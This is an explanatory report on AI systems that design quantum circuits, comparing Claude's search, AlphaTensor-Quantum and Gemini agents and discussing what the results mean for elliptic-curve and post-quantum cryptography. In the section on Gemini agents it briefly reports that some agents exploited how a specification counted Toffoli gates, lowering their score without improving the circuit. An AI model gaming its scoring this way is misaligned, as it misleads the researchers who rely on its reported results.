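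Neutral atoms, which lasers can move around, provide such connections, but they are slow. A post by MindStudio, a software vendor, describes an estimate that a neutral-atom machine with about 26,000 physical qubits could break a key on P-256, another 256-bit curve, in a few days. The post gives Google's Toffoli counts as 17 and 19 million, but Google's paper has 70 and 90 million, so the post's figures need checking against the original estimate. Still, one would expect this hardware to need far fewer qubits and far longer runs.

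### What the combined cost leaves out

The combined cost is the number of Toffoli gates times the peak number of qubits, so it leaves out all other gates. Looking up a 256-bit coordinate in a table of 65,536 entries counts as 65,536 Toffoli gates. The lookup also flips an output qubit for every 1 in the table, which takes about 8.4 million CNOT operations. A surface-code machine can flip many qubits in one step, but only if it has free paths to all of them.

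Kroell and colleagues' estimates for a chemistry calculation show that cutting Toffoli gates can reduce running time by a smaller proportion. They compiled two versions for the same machine of 6,808 physical qubits. One needs 2.90 billion Toffoli gates and runs for 1.10 days, while the other needs 2.00 billion and runs for 0.98 days. The 31% saving in gates shortened the run by only 11%. For a larger version of the problem, halving the gates shortened the run by 35%.

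The machine's layout matters too. In one of the two architectures that Kroell and colleagues compare, some operations need a corridor of extra physical qubits beside the logical ones. In the other, all logical qubits share one layer for these operations and have to wait for access to it. The same logical circuit therefore takes more space on the first machine and more time on the second, but its combined use of space and time is identical on both.

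The score also ignores which gates can run at the same time. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), who use a language model to build quantum circuits for attacking ciphers, count Toffoli depth separately. This is the number of successive layers of Toffoli gates when independent gates run together. Two designs with invented numbers show why it matters:

| Design | Toffoli gates | Toffoli depth | Qubits | Combined cost | Time with one factory | Time with enough factories |
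|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 138 ms | 10 ms |
| Parallel | 1,200 | 300 | 120 | 144,000 | 165 ms | 3 ms |

The serial design has the better score and performs better on a machine with one factory. On a machine with enough factories to supply every layer, it takes more than three times as long as the other design.

A design with a lower product of gates and qubits can still need a larger machine. Schrottenloher's point addition with 1,446 qubits has a product 28% lower than Claude's. Under the assumptions of the one-factory estimate, it would finish in about 4 minutes instead of 9 but need 2.8 million physical qubits instead of 1.84 million. Li and colleagues found the same for RSA. Their circuits range from 1,306 to 2,919 logical qubits, and the one with the lowest product has 2,433, nearly twice as many as the smallest.

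Even the logical qubit count can be misleading, because a design with more logical qubits can need fewer physical ones. In one of Kroell and colleagues' designs, adding logical qubits as working space shortened the run enough to reduce the code distance from 15 to 13. Each logical qubit then needed fewer physical qubits, which lowered the machine's total despite the added space.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge, as 林 reports, that the right score depends on the hardware and the application. Their score is reasonable for a search that has to rank thousands of candidates before anyone knows which machine will run them. But a team with a particular machine in mind would do better to score candidates by estimated running time and reject any that don't fit on the machine.

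### A 12-fold saving inside a larger algorithm

Cutting the DQI decoder's Toffoli gates nearly 12-fold would reduce the total for a whole DQI run only about 5-fold. The same cut reduces the total less when a subroutine makes up a smaller share of its algorithm. If a subroutine accounts for 60% of an algorithm's Toffoli gates, a 12-fold cut shrinks that share to 5% of the original total. The other 40% is unchanged, so the algorithm needs 45% of its original gates, a 2.2-fold reduction. Removing the subroutine's gates entirely would reduce the total only 2.5-fold.

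The saving is smaller still if the factor of 12 refers to the number of gates multiplied by the number of qubits. If the reduction were split evenly, the subroutine's gate and qubit counts would each fall by a factor of about 3.5. The algorithm would then need 57% of its original gates, a 1.7-fold reduction. Its peak qubit count might not fall at all, because another part of the algorithm may need as many qubits as the old subroutine did.

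Li and colleagues extended an AI-guided search from single subroutines to a whole factoring circuit. Improving one of the circuit's four stages often didn't lower the peak number of qubits, because the stages share temporary qubits. Some changes also left stray signs that a later stage had to correct. The largest saving in gates came from changing the whole pipeline so that up to 24 small primes share each lookup. Earlier circuits do a separate lookup for each of about 20,000 small primes.

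The algorithm therefore determines which subroutines are worth improving. In Kroell and colleagues' chemistry calculation, loading and applying rotation angles takes 65% to 70% of the cycles. Doing this 12 times faster would make the whole run about 2.5 to 2.8 times faster. The same speedup for a part that takes 5% of the cycles would shorten the run by less than 5%.

### FeMoco and the case for better circuits

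Anthropic argues that better circuits could bring practical quantum computers sooner, and cites the history of one chemistry problem. FeMoco is a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon atoms in nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists would like to calculate the cluster's lowest energy to help them understand how the enzyme works. The 2017 estimate for this calculation was about 50 trillion Toffoli gates. Anthropic puts today's figure at about 340 million, a nearly 150,000-fold reduction.

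At 10 µs per gate, the savings cut the running time from 16 years under the 2017 estimate to an hour, which would make the problem practical to solve on the same hardware. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* argues more generally that the arrival of useful quantum computing depends on better algorithms as much as on better hardware.

The argument is sound, but most of the progress on FeMoco came from changing how the molecule's energy is written down rather than from making a subroutine more efficient. Kroell and colleagues trace the progress to a series of such changes. The quantum algorithm repeats one large block of gates, and the number of repetitions is proportional to a quantity called λ, which depends on how the energy is written. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (2025) presents a method that lowers the effective λ from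 15.9 to 5.5 for a smaller cluster of iron and sulfur. That removes almost two thirds of the repetitions, whatever is inside the block. Claude's circuits would instead reduce the work inside such blocks. The two kinds of saving multiply, but the saving from Claude's circuits is subject to the limit described above.

Improvements in hardware and algorithms are also linked. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025) reports a 427-fold speedup for FeMoco over an earlier design. Part of that speedup comes from arranging the calculation for a machine that leaves fewer of its qubits idle.

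Kroell and colleagues' own design for the smaller standard model of FeMoco uses cat qubits, superconducting devices that almost never flip between 0 and 1, so the code only has to correct phase errors. With 6,808 cat qubits, the calculation takes about a day. This estimate assumes a bit-flip rate of about 10⁻¹⁶; at 10⁻¹¹, the machine would need about 12,000 cat qubits. At equal speed, a surface-code machine would need 15 to 39 times as many physical qubits as this type of design. The calculation takes 2 billion Toffoli gates, about six times Anthropic's figure, probably in part because the layout saves qubits by repeating table lookups.

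Classical computing has also improved. In 2019, researchers showed that classical computers could handle the smaller FeMoco model. In 2026, another team estimated the energy of the larger one to about the accuracy chemists want, with an idealized running time of under a minute on the Frontier supercomputer. That estimate relies on extrapolation and has no formal error bound, but it is why Kroell and colleagues treat FeMoco as a benchmark rather than a demonstration of quantum advantage. More efficient quantum circuits bring a useful machine nearer only for problems that classical methods don't solve first.

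### The machines of 2026

Present machines are small compared with these requirements. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) reports that IBM's and Google's superconducting chips have passed 100 qubits. Two-qubit operations on these chips fail slightly more often than the 0.1% rate assumed in the estimates above. Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine makes fewer errors, but ion traps are orders of magnitude slower. Neutral-atom machines had many more qubits but were still less accurate.

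The individual parts of an error-corrected machine are beginning to work. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, a team that included Lukin purified magic states on logical qubits. In July 2026, Quantinuum's *A New State in Quantum Computing* announced a different route, in which an exotic state of matter protects the gates and could reduce the need for magic states. Křelina's Czech news roundup, *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, covers record error correction and real-time correction alongside Claude's circuits. Real-time correction matters here because the reaction time limits how fast Toffoli gates can follow one another.

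Researchers have also started to measure the overhead of this protection on actual devices. *QUOPS Benchmark* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a test from Sandia National Laboratories that scores machines from Google, IBM and Quantinuum and compares performance with and without error correction on the same machine.

A machine with 3,000 physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1% would have room for two logical qubits at distance 25, and no room for a factory. Claude's point addition needs 935 logical qubits. Better circuits can close part of that gap, and going from Google's 1,175 logical qubits to 935 cuts the storage by about a fifth. Closing the rest, a factor of several hundred, requires larger machines, lower error rates and denser codes.

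## How does this work compare with other AI systems that design quantum circuits?

Other AI systems had made quantum circuits smaller before Claude did. In 2024, a team from Google DeepMind and the quantum-computer maker Quantinuum released AlphaTensor-Quantum, which takes a finished circuit and looks for an equivalent one with fewer T gates. *Quantum circuit optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it matched the best human designs for several useful circuits. In November 2026, a month after the Claude preprint, another DeepMind team published results from Gemini agents that had to prove each circuit correct before it counted.

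### A game of removing T gates

AlphaTensor-Quantum counts only T gates. It ignores Clifford gates, such as CNOT and Hadamard, because a T gate takes about a hundred times the resources of a CNOT between neighbouring qubits.

In a circuit of CNOT and T gates, every T gate acts on the exclusive-or of some of the input qubits, so a list of those qubits describes the gate. The system combines the lists into a cube of 0s and 1s called the signature tensor, with one row, column and layer for each qubit. The entry for three qubits is 1 if an odd number of lists contain all three. Two circuits have the same tensor exactly when they do the same thing apart from Clifford gates. Any collection of lists with the same tensor therefore describes an equivalent circuit, and a collection with fewer lists uses fewer T gates.

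The "else" example from the first section shows how this saves gates. It had two Toffoli gates that share the control s and the target t. The other control is c for one gate and d for the other. (The gate with d acts when s is 0, but only Clifford gates are needed to account for that.) Without spare qubits, a Toffoli gate takes seven T gates, so the pair takes 14:

| Circuit | Lists of qubits, one per T gate | T gates |
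|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gate with c | s, c, t, sc, st, ct, sct | 7 |
| Toffoli gate with d | s, d, t, sd, st, dt, sdt | 7 |
| Both gates, after cancelling | c, d, sc, sd, ct, dt, sct, sdt | 8 |
| Shorter collection with the same tensor | s, t, st, cd, scd, cdt, scdt | 7 |

The lists s, t and st occur in both gates. Two T gates on the same exclusive-or make a Clifford gate, so these three pairs drop out and eight T gates remain. The last row produces the same tensor with seven T gates. It describes a single Toffoli gate controlled by s and by the exclusive-or of c and d, which is the same rearrangement as in the first section.

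AlphaTensor-Quantum searches for short collections by playing a single-player game. Each move picks a list and subtracts its contribution from the tensor, and the game ends when every entry is 0. Each move loses one point, so the shortest collection gets the best score. With 60 qubits, each turn has about 10¹⁸ possible moves, so the system uses a neural network to pick out promising ones and a tree search to look ahead, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

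The scoring also reflects that a Toffoli gate needs fewer resources when the machine has spare qubits and can measure them. With an efficient magic-state factory, it then needs the same resources as two T gates. When seven moves in a row form a Toffoli gate, the game gives back five of the seven points it deducted for them, leaving a total penalty of two. The system has no other information about this construction and learns from the scores when to use it.

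### What AlphaTensor-Quantum found

AlphaTensor-Quantum matched or beat all earlier methods of reducing T gates on every benchmark circuit it could handle without splitting the circuit into parts. For the smallest circuits, a separate program proved that no shorter solution exists. AlphaTensor-Quantum also reduced one five-qubit circuit from four Toffoli gates to one.

The system also halved the Toffoli count of adders from 2004, matching Gidney's 2018 design, which clears temporary values by measuring them. People had taken more than ten years to find that trick, and the system rediscovered it on its own. It also matched the best human designs for circuits that select one of many operations and for parts of a FeMoco simulation.

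Its most surprising result was in multiplication over finite fields with 2ᵐ elements. The schoolbook method splits each factor into two parts and multiplies every part by every other, which takes four products. Karatsuba's method gets by with three, at the price of some extra additions, and additions in these fields need only CNOT gates. Applying the method again to each part makes the saving grow with m. AlphaTensor-Quantum received schoolbook circuits and returned these:

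| Field | Toffoli gates before | Toffoli gates after |
|---|---|---|
| 2² elements | 4 | 3 |
| 2⁴ elements | 16 | 9 |
| 2⁸ elements | 64 | 29 |
| 2¹⁰ elements | 100 | 46 |

The first two rows are exactly what Karatsuba's method gives. Ruiz and colleagues knew of no earlier quantum circuit for these fields that grew more slowly than m².

The system's main limitation is circuit size. The method must remove every Hadamard gate from the middle of a circuit before it can build a tensor, and each removal adds a qubit. A five-qubit Fourier transform grows to 43 qubits this way. When a circuit ends up with more than 60 qubits, the team usually cuts it into pieces and optimizes each one separately, which can miss savings that span more than one piece. One 36-qubit adder got worse, going from the equivalent of 68 T gates to 94.

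Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025), in *Reusability Report*, tried to reproduce the results on three small circuits. Without the special scoring for Toffoli gates, they got the same T counts as the original team. With it, they matched the original T count for one circuit but got 12 instead of 4 for each of the other two. Doubling two training settings reduced those counts to 8 and 10, so the remaining gap may come from less computing power. The original work used more than 3,600 of Google's TPU chips, and the public code replaces some original components and doesn't include the exact settings for each experiment.

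Zen and colleagues also trained a single agent on random circuits with 5 to 8 qubits, so that it wouldn't need retraining for each new circuit. It simplified a circuit in about 20 seconds, while conventional optimizers take a fraction of a second. On average, its results were better than theirs at 5 and 6 qubits, but worse at 8. Zen and colleagues conclude that AlphaTensor-Quantum is probably worth the computation only for building blocks that many algorithms share. Claude's eight tasks are building blocks of this kind.

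### Rewriting a circuit or starting from a specification

Gu and colleagues criticize automatic optimizers for only producing variations on their starting design. This criticism applies less to AlphaTensor-Quantum than to programs that swap a few gates at a time. AlphaTensor-Quantum can use any collection of lists with the right tensor, however different from the starting design, and the multiplication result shows that this can amount to a new algorithm.

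AlphaTensor-Quantum can redesign only the piece of a circuit it is working on. In the decoder for DQI, Claude replaced Euclid's algorithm with Berlekamp–Massey. The baseline decoder had about 5.1 million Toffoli gates, while the largest benchmark circuit for AlphaTensor-Quantum had 351. AlphaTensor-Quantum would have to cut the decoder into thousands of pieces, and each piece would still have to compute the same intermediate values. Those values belong to Euclid's algorithm, so the decoder would still run Euclid's algorithm, but with fewer gates per step.

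AlphaTensor-Quantum also can't take advantage of permission to fail on some inputs, because a circuit that does so has a different tensor. This rules out Claude's decoder and point addition, which both fail on rare inputs. AlphaTensor-Quantum doesn't count qubits either, whereas Claude's score penalizes them as much as gates.

AlphaTensor-Quantum's answers don't need testing. If the contributions of its moves add up to the starting tensor, the T gates are correct, and standard methods supply the Clifford gates. The evidence that Claude's larger circuits are correct comes from tests on a sample of random inputs.

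### Program search before Claude

Claude's method comes from a different line of work, in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, made discoveries in mathematics in this way. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025, and starting from a minimal code skeleton, it designed much of a procedure that searches for ways to multiply matrices (Google DeepMind, 2025). One method it found needs 48 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. The original AlphaTensor had worked on the same kind of problem by learning to play a game, whereas AlphaEvolve improved the program that does the searching. Others have since applied AlphaEvolve outside mathematics. The chemistry-software company Schrödinger used it to run machine-learned models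 of the forces between atoms about four times faster (Google DeepMind, 2026). Gu and colleagues reportedly used OpenEvolve, the open-source version, so their contribution was to apply this kind of search to reversible circuits with a stronger model and a suitable evaluator.

### Gemini agents that have to prove their circuits correct

A sampling evaluator works only for circuits that an ordinary computer can follow one string of bits at a time. Most complete quantum algorithms create interference on purpose, so they can't be checked this way. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* describes how the DeepMind team replaced the tests with proofs. The team wrote a library in Lean for describing quantum programs, including measurements, branches that depend on their outcomes, and loops. An agent must submit each program with a proof that the program is correct and uses no more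 than the stated resources.

The proofs work backwards from the desired result. Consider the three-gate circuit from the first section, which should flip t when a, b and c are all 1 and leave the spare qubit s at 0:

| Point in the circuit | What must hold there |
|---|---|
| After gate 3 | s is 0, and t has flipped if a, b and c are all 1 |
| Before gate 3 | s equals a AND b, and t has flipped if a, b and c are all 1 |
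| Before gate 2 | s equals a AND b, and t has its original value |
| Before gate 1 | s is 0, and t has its original value |

The last row is how the circuit starts, so this proves the circuit correct for all 16 combinations of a, b, c and t without testing any of them. The argument would not be any longer if the circuit had 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. For general quantum states, a condition can hold to any degree between 0 and 1, and the library proves bounds on that degree.

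Researchers start a search by writing a specification in Lean that states what the program must do and leaves gaps for the program, the resources it uses and the proofs. The agents fill the gaps. They could make the task easier by weakening the theorem or adding a false assumption, so a separate checker compares every submission with the original specification.

This doesn't help when the specification has a loophole. Some agents exploited the way one specification counted Toffoli gates, which lowered their score without improving the circuit, and the researchers had to revise the specification.

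Several teams of agents, all running on Gemini 4 Carbon, worked on each scientific problem. They shared verified programs, useful lemmas and notes on dead ends through a wiki, and met at scheduled conferences to criticize one another's unproved ideas. On the photochemistry problem, the lead passed between teams eight times after the first team's initial run. Averaged over the three scientific problems, 61% of the improvement came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. These shares are approximate because one proof often combined ideas from several sources.

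### What the agents improved

For four of the five problems, the team measured the number of T gates times the number of qubits:

| Problem | Baseline | New circuit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | more than 108 million | 370,000 | more than 290 times |
| Stopping power in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven reaction of a molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
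| Energies of a drug-metabolizing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

The fusion problem is to calculate how quickly hydrogen fuel slows down the energetic helium nuclei that fusion produces. The fuel ignites only if it absorbs enough of their energy. The circuit simulates one such nucleus and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. The team built its baseline from a 2024 paper, whose design needs 5,650 logical qubits, and the new circuit needs 4,338.

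Most of the gain came from changing how the circuit represents the electrons. The number of simulation steps depends on the strongest interaction the qubits could describe, even in states that never occur in nature. The new circuit switches to representing the electrons on a grid of positions before it applies the electric forces. Pauli's exclusion principle allows at most two electrons at each grid point, and the circuit uses this limit to keep states that break it from adding steps. This cut the steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates. Together with the smaller number of qubits, that accounts for nearly all of the 11.8-fold reduction.

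In the photochemistry problem, the circuit simulates a molecule's 187 electrons and also its 47 atomic nuclei, because both move on similar timescales when light drives a reaction. The baseline is a 2026 estimate that the team lowered further by applying later work from the same group. Three changes made most of the difference:

- The circuit copies the positions of two interacting particles into spare qubits, which it can clear by measurement. The old design swapped the particles into fixed places and back.
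- It obtains the factor 1/r in the electric force as an average over random choices from a table, so it needs no multiplication.
- It treats a nucleus with charge 6 as six separate unit charges in the same place, which simplifies the preparation of the superposition.

Cytochrome P450 is an enzyme that breaks down most human medicines, and the circuit estimates the energies of a short-lived form of it that drives these reactions. The old design looks up rotation angles in a table, using a binary number as the address. The new one gives each table entry its own qubit and sets only the chosen one to 1. It can then read the angles with Clifford gates alone. Earlier researchers had considered this encoding, found it slightly worse because it needs extra qubits, and suggested mixing it with the binary one. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026) reports that the agents made the mixture work and that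 the qubit count fell from 481 to 333.

The fifth problem is a version of Grover's search, which finds marked items in a long list by querying a subroutine that recognizes them. The circuit may make several queries at once in each round, and the score is the expected number of rounds. Compared with the best published method for each setting, the new circuits reduce the number of rounds by a factor of up to 1.22 for finding one marked item and up to 2.57 for finding them all. They only match the old methods at finding a single item when there is one query per round or only one marked item. Test runs could not establish these results because they describe how the number of rounds grows for very long lists.

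### The three methods side by side

| | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Claude's search | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a finished circuit | a task description and an evaluator | a specification in Lean |
| Freedom to change the algorithm | any circuit with exactly the same function, within one piece | any algorithm the evaluator can test, with failures on some tasks | any algorithm that meets the specification |
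| Check | exact, through the tensor | mostly random tests, plus Lean proofs for part of one task | Lean proof of correctness and cost |
| Scale | up to 72 qubits in one piece | 935 qubits and 4 million Toffoli gates for point addition | more than 5,600 qubits for photochemistry |
| What it minimizes | T gates | Toffoli gates × peak qubits | T gates × qubits, or rounds of queries |
| Result | matched the best human designs in several applications | fewer gates and qubits on seven of eight tasks | 2.49 to 290 times lower on four problems, up to 2.57 times fewer rounds on the fifth |

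The Gemini agents' freedom is also limited. The enzyme specification fixes how the circuit represents the molecule's energy, and changes to that representation produced much of the recent progress in quantum chemistry. The photochemistry specification requires the right answer even for states that can't occur in nature, which rules out the kind of saving that helped so much in the fusion problem. The team chose this requirement to match the baseline.

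Requiring proof also makes some of Claude's savings harder to obtain. Claude justified the decoder's small memory reserve by simulation. To use the same idea with a Lean specification, an agent would have to prove a bound on the failure rate, and the specification would have to permit failures.

### Why the improvement factors don't form a ranking

The figures "290 times" and "39 times" don't show that Gemini is better at this work than Claude, because such figures depend on the baseline. The arcsine baseline is a general construction from 2018. For the enzyme, the DeepMind team took a published estimate of 2.26 × 10¹² and roughly halved it with recent improvements before comparing. Against the published number, the same circuit would have been about 5.2 times better instead of 2.49 times. In some ways the 2.49-fold improvement is the more impressive result, because specialists had spent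 years reducing the resources for that calculation.

The factors also differ in how much of the computation they cover. Claude's 12-fold reduction applies to a decoder, and the saving for the whole optimization algorithm is smaller. The 11.8-fold reduction for fusion applies to the whole simulation of the particles' motion.

Comparisons also depend on how gates are counted. A Toffoli gate counts as seven T gates without spare qubits, four with Gidney's construction, and two with the factory that Ruiz and colleagues assume. Their five-qubit benchmark went from four Toffoli gates to one, a fourfold reduction. Counting seven T gates for each old Toffoli gate and two for the new one would make the same change a 14-fold reduction.

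### The arcsine, a task in common

Claude and the Gemini agents both designed circuits that compute an arcsine. Claude's task was to compute arcsin(C/λ), the rotation angle in HHL, and the DeepMind paper lists solving linear equations as one use of its arcsine circuit. But Claude's circuit starts from λ, so it also has to handle the division, while the Gemini circuit is given the number whose arcsine it computes. The baselines probably differ too. A direct comparison would require running both searches on the same specification, with the same precision and permitted errors.

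The arcsine task in the DeepMind experiment allows a comparison of the two ways of checking, because the agents solved it in two stages. In the first, they used only gates that an ordinary computer can simulate quickly, as Claude did. This reduced the circuit to 4,152 T gates on 100 qubits, about 260 times better than the baseline. In the second, they could use any gates as long as they proved the result in Lean. They found a more efficient way to look up coefficients, which cut the count by another 11%, to 3,698 T gates on the same number of qubits. Quick tests were therefore enough for nearly all of the gain on this task, but the first stage wasn't available for the three scientific simulations.

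AlphaTensor-Quantum and Claude share no complete task, but the two methods could be used on the same circuit. Much of the DQI decoder's work is multiplying elements of a finite field. If the field has 2¹² elements, the trend in AlphaTensor-Quantum's results suggests that each multiplication would need 50 to 60 Toffoli gates, compared with 144 for the schoolbook method. That would lower the earlier rough estimate for the decoder's multiplications from 360,000 gates to between 125,000 and 150,000. The saving would be smaller if Claude's circuit already uses a faster multiplication method. If it doesn't, a designer could use a language model to choose the algorithm and an exact optimizer to shrink the small parts that the algorithm repeats most often.

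## How was the work received, and what does it change for cryptography?

Outside quantum-computing researchers, security specialists and cryptocurrency developers have said little in public about Claude's circuits. Between mid-October and early December 2026, the response came mostly from news sites and from researchers who cited the preprint in their own papers. Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the circuits or a correction to them.

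Other results in this field quickly drew reactions from named experts. Gidney commented on Luo's 835-qubit circuit, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to a different Anthropic result, about lattice cryptography, in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) on November 30, the day the news broke. Anthropic had briefed many cryptographers on that result in advance, which probably helped it get a quick response. The elliptic-curve circuit was also less newsworthy to specialists because it set no record for qubit or gate count.

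### What later papers took from it

Li and colleagues redesigned a circuit for breaking RSA-2048 and stored their versions in the file format that Gu and colleagues introduced. The version with the lowest combined gate and qubit requirements uses 978 million Toffoli gates and 2,433 qubits. Gidney's 2025 design needs 6.4 billion gates but only 1,435 qubits.

Li and colleagues could not rely on random tests alone. To save qubits, they shortened some registers so far that a number overflows about once in 10 billion cases. By the 3/N rule, it would take about 30 billion passed tests to show that the failure rate is that low. They instead calculated an upper limit on the overflows and used algebra to check the signs for every possible combination of measurement outcomes at once.

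In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) study an attack on secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve. They cite the preprint but take their point-addition circuit from the ecdsa.fail contest. They want to minimize the size of the longest uninterrupted quantum computation, measured in qubits times Toffoli gates. Using a contest circuit was sensible because the 893-qubit entry has a lower product than Claude's circuit.

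Their method replaces one long run of Shor's algorithm with many short ones. A shorter run superposes fewer values of the two numbers u and v, and so reveals less about the key. If a run superposes |S| values on a curve with r points, they prove that it reveals at most

log₂(1 + (|S| − 1)/r)

bits. For secp256k1, r is about 2²⁵⁶, so a run with 2²⁶⁸ values reveals at most about 12 of the key's 256 bits. An ordinary computer then combines the results. The best design uses 102 runs, and each takes 11.9 million Toffoli gates on 1,246 qubits. By the product of the two counts, a recent one-run design with 1,457 qubits is 3.87 times as large. But the 102 runs together take 8.79 times as much work as three attempts with that design.

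Guang and colleagues also report that one of the approximate ecdsa.fail circuits fails on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs, almost ten times the 0.02% that Claude's task allowed. If the contest's 893-qubit entry fails about as often, some of its savings over Claude's circuits come from a looser error requirement. If errors are unrelated, 28 additions with a 0.192% failure rate could change the probability of success by up to 46 percentage points, compared with 15 at 0.02%. Guang and colleagues handle these failures by randomizing the inputs and discarding runs that show signs of failure.

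*Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm* (2026), part of a project on machine-checked quantum factoring, also lists the preprint among its references. Sharma and Lau modelled their search for financial circuits on Claude's. So far, other researchers have taken up the search method and the file format more visibly than the circuits.

### The 17-fold headline

According to Antipov's headline, Claude Mythos had reduced the resources needed to break cryptography by a factor of 17. Antipov is more careful in the article, explaining that the comparison is with the most compact earlier design, but doesn't mention that other published designs need fewer gates than Claude's. Even a reader who finishes the article could therefore conclude that attacks had become 17 times easier.

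林 left the factor out of the headline, wrote about how the circuit clears its temporary values, and stressed that the figures are logical resource counts for particular tasks. Journalists could have found a stronger baseline in Ivezic's report on the 893-qubit contest entry.

The abstract of the preprint by Gu and colleagues doesn't include the 17-fold figure. The summary at the top of Anthropic's post lists "number theory" among the sources of the tasks and doesn't mention breaking encryption. These omissions avoid alarm, but readers have to find out for themselves that one of the eight tasks is the main step in an attack on widely used cryptography.

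### What the circuit could help an attacker do

Someone who can work out a private key from its public key can sign as its owner. On Bitcoin, they can then spend the owner's coins. Elsewhere, they could impersonate a website or a software publisher. Many systems also use elliptic curves to agree on encryption keys, so an attacker who records traffic today could decrypt it later. These attacks all need an error-corrected quantum computer hundreds of times larger than present ones.

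Some bitcoins are locked to a public key that anyone can already read, so an attacker could take days to derive the private key. Other coins are locked to a hash of the public key, which hides the key until the owner spends them. The attacker then has to finish before the network confirms the payment, which takes about ten minutes on average.

The second attack depends on speed. At 10 microseconds per Toffoli gate, a full attack with Claude's circuit, which uses 118 million gates, would take about 20 minutes, which is usually too slow. IonQ's 40-million-gate design would take under seven minutes. For attacks on keys that are already visible, qubit count matters more than speed. Claude's circuit needs fewer qubits than Schrottenloher's, and the contest entry needs fewer still.

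Claude's more efficient point addition doesn't help attack hash functions or symmetric ciphers such as AES, because neither uses elliptic curves. Shor's algorithm also breaks RSA, but with a different circuit. Post-quantum schemes, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, are based on other mathematical problems, so the point addition doesn't weaken them either.

### Are post-quantum schemes still safe?

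The post-quantum standards are safe from this circuit, but the lattice result of November 30 weakens the theoretical case for two of the main ones, ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their designers gave the lattices extra algebraic structure to make the schemes faster, and an AI system at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

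For lattices of fixed rank, the algorithm's running time grows as n^(O(log n)), where n measures the size of the structure. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth for large n. With n = 256, for example, 2ⁿ is 2²⁵⁶, while n^(log₂ n) is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. But the O can hide a constant factor in the exponent, and a factor of 3 would raise the second figure to 2¹⁹². These figures are illustrations, not estimates for either standard.

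Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that schemes of this kind were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he noted that the algorithm was apparently impractical even on a large quantum computer. He later added, as reproduced in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The result's importance for encryption could depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank.

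*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the standards as only slightly weakened. This is compatible with Aaronson's first reaction, which was about how the difficulty grows in theory, because Otto was writing about the danger to real systems. According to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes, Anthropic reported lower "long-term confidence" in the two standards but no practical threat. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure.

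### The December 2026 announcement

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before announcing them. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

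These findings have no known connection to the October circuits. Claude's point addition makes an attack that Peter Shor published in 1994 more efficient to run on a future quantum computer. It reveals no new flaw in elliptic curves.

Anthropic had also published cryptographic results in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real cipher. With four announcements in just over four months, it is easy to confuse them:

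| Date in 2026 | Result | What it affects | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Attacks on HAWK and shortened AES | no system in use at the time | described publicly |
| October 15 | More efficient point addition | elliptic curves, once a large quantum computer exists | circuits and code published |
| November 30 | Quantum algorithm for structured lattices | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory | paper published |
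| December 5 | Weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI | unnamed algorithms, not the newer US post-quantum standards | withheld |

### Does the circuit change when to migrate?

Claude's circuits hardly bring an attack closer, because better circuits were already public. If the number of logical qubits in the largest machines doubles every two years, going from Schrottenloher's 1,192 qubits to Claude's 935 would bring an attack forward by about eight months. But the 893-qubit entry had already brought it forward by ten months.

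The trend across all these designs is a better reason to migrate quickly than any single circuit. Guang and colleagues report that entrants in the ecdsa.fail contest reduced the product of qubit count and gate count for one point addition by 86%. An organization that plans its migration around today's best circuit is assuming that this progress will stop.

Official timetables already call for replacing elliptic-curve cryptography. In a 2024 draft, the US standards agency NIST proposed to disallow it, along with RSA, after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations in 2025 to complete their migration to post-quantum cryptography by 2035.

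The most recent US advice is more urgent. In early December, the National Security Agency called on the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, according to the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum*. It was responding to the AI companies' undisclosed findings, not the October circuits. The NSA and two other US government bodies also said those findings posed no immediate, widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027.

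The lattice result isn't a good reason to delay moving from elliptic-curve to lattice-based cryptography. Shor's algorithm would break a 256-bit elliptic curve on a machine with about a thousand logical qubits, while the known attack on structured lattices is impractical even on a large quantum computer.

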